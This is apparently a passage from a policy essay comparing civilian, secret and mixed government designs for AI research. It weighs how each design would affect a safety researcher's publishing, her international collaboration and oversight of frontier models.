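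Current staff have also influenced the debate. An Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Amodei confirmed some of this reporting and said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, though he did not say the staff's concerns had caused the delay. The public learned of these concerns because employees talked to a reporter. In a secret project, that could be a crime if they revealed details about the models.

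The effect of a state job on trust abroad is less certain. A Chinese official might assume that an American government scientist says what Washington wants, but he already has reason to doubt a company scientist, whose employer competes with Chinese firms and sells its services to the Pentagon. A government scientist at least speaks with official authority when she makes an offer. Trust may depend less on who employs the scientist than on whether the other side can check what she reports. In 1988 Soviet and American weapons scientists accepted each other's results because both teams could measure the same explosion, although neither team was independent of its government.

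### Civilian, secret and mixed designs

A civilian design would leave most of the researcher's activities alone. The strongest example is CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose founding convention forbids military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. Under similar rules, she could publish all three papers and go to Singapore. But CERN's particle collisions are of no use to an army, while a model that finds weaknesses in software is useful to anyone attacking a rival. Governments would probably take a civilian AI laboratory's most capable models away as soon as they became a military advantage. A public body like the Tennessee Valley Authority could face the same problem. According to Kim, advocates of such a body want the government to be more involved in managing AI models for codebreaking and national defence, as well as computing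 capacity, electricity and data.

Under a secret design, by contrast, she would see everything, and her advice would reach officials who could act on it the same day. But she would have to give up most of what makes her a member of a transnational community, as the Soviet and American weapons designers did for decades. If her government misread the evidence, scientists elsewhere could not correct it.

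Britain's institute already combines open and restricted work. It belongs to a civilian department and publishes its methods and general findings, but some of its staff test unreleased models for dangers, such as help with biological weapons, where publishing the full results would be unsafe. American officials tried something similar in November 2024, when they set up a group in which their safety institute worked with the defence and energy departments to test models for national security risks.

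A nationalised developer could keep its models and their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, in a secure building. An open institute next door would develop tests on public models and share them with scientists in any country. A researcher might spend half her week in each. She could not publish her paper on the most capable model, but she could show a Chinese friend the test itself, and he could run it on a Chinese model and tell her whether it worked.

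A government could easily abuse such a division, because the same officials decide which results to classify. They might classify an embarrassing finding and release a reassuring one. Three rules would make this harder. Reviewers could have a fixed deadline, after which silence counts as approval. A law could guarantee named scientists the right to attend certain meetings abroad in an individual capacity, unless an official gives an outside body written reasons for refusing. Congress could also give these scientists a protected way to report safety concerns, like the protection for private AI staff that Wiblin thinks both parties might support.

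A golden share or a law with embedded evaluators would change the researcher's position least, since she would remain a private employee. The evaluators would have the harder job, because they would see a company's secrets on the public's behalf and might need clearances if the government classified what they found. Amodei's proposal would give them access to the models, but Congress would have to decide whether they could share what they saw with anyone outside their own country.
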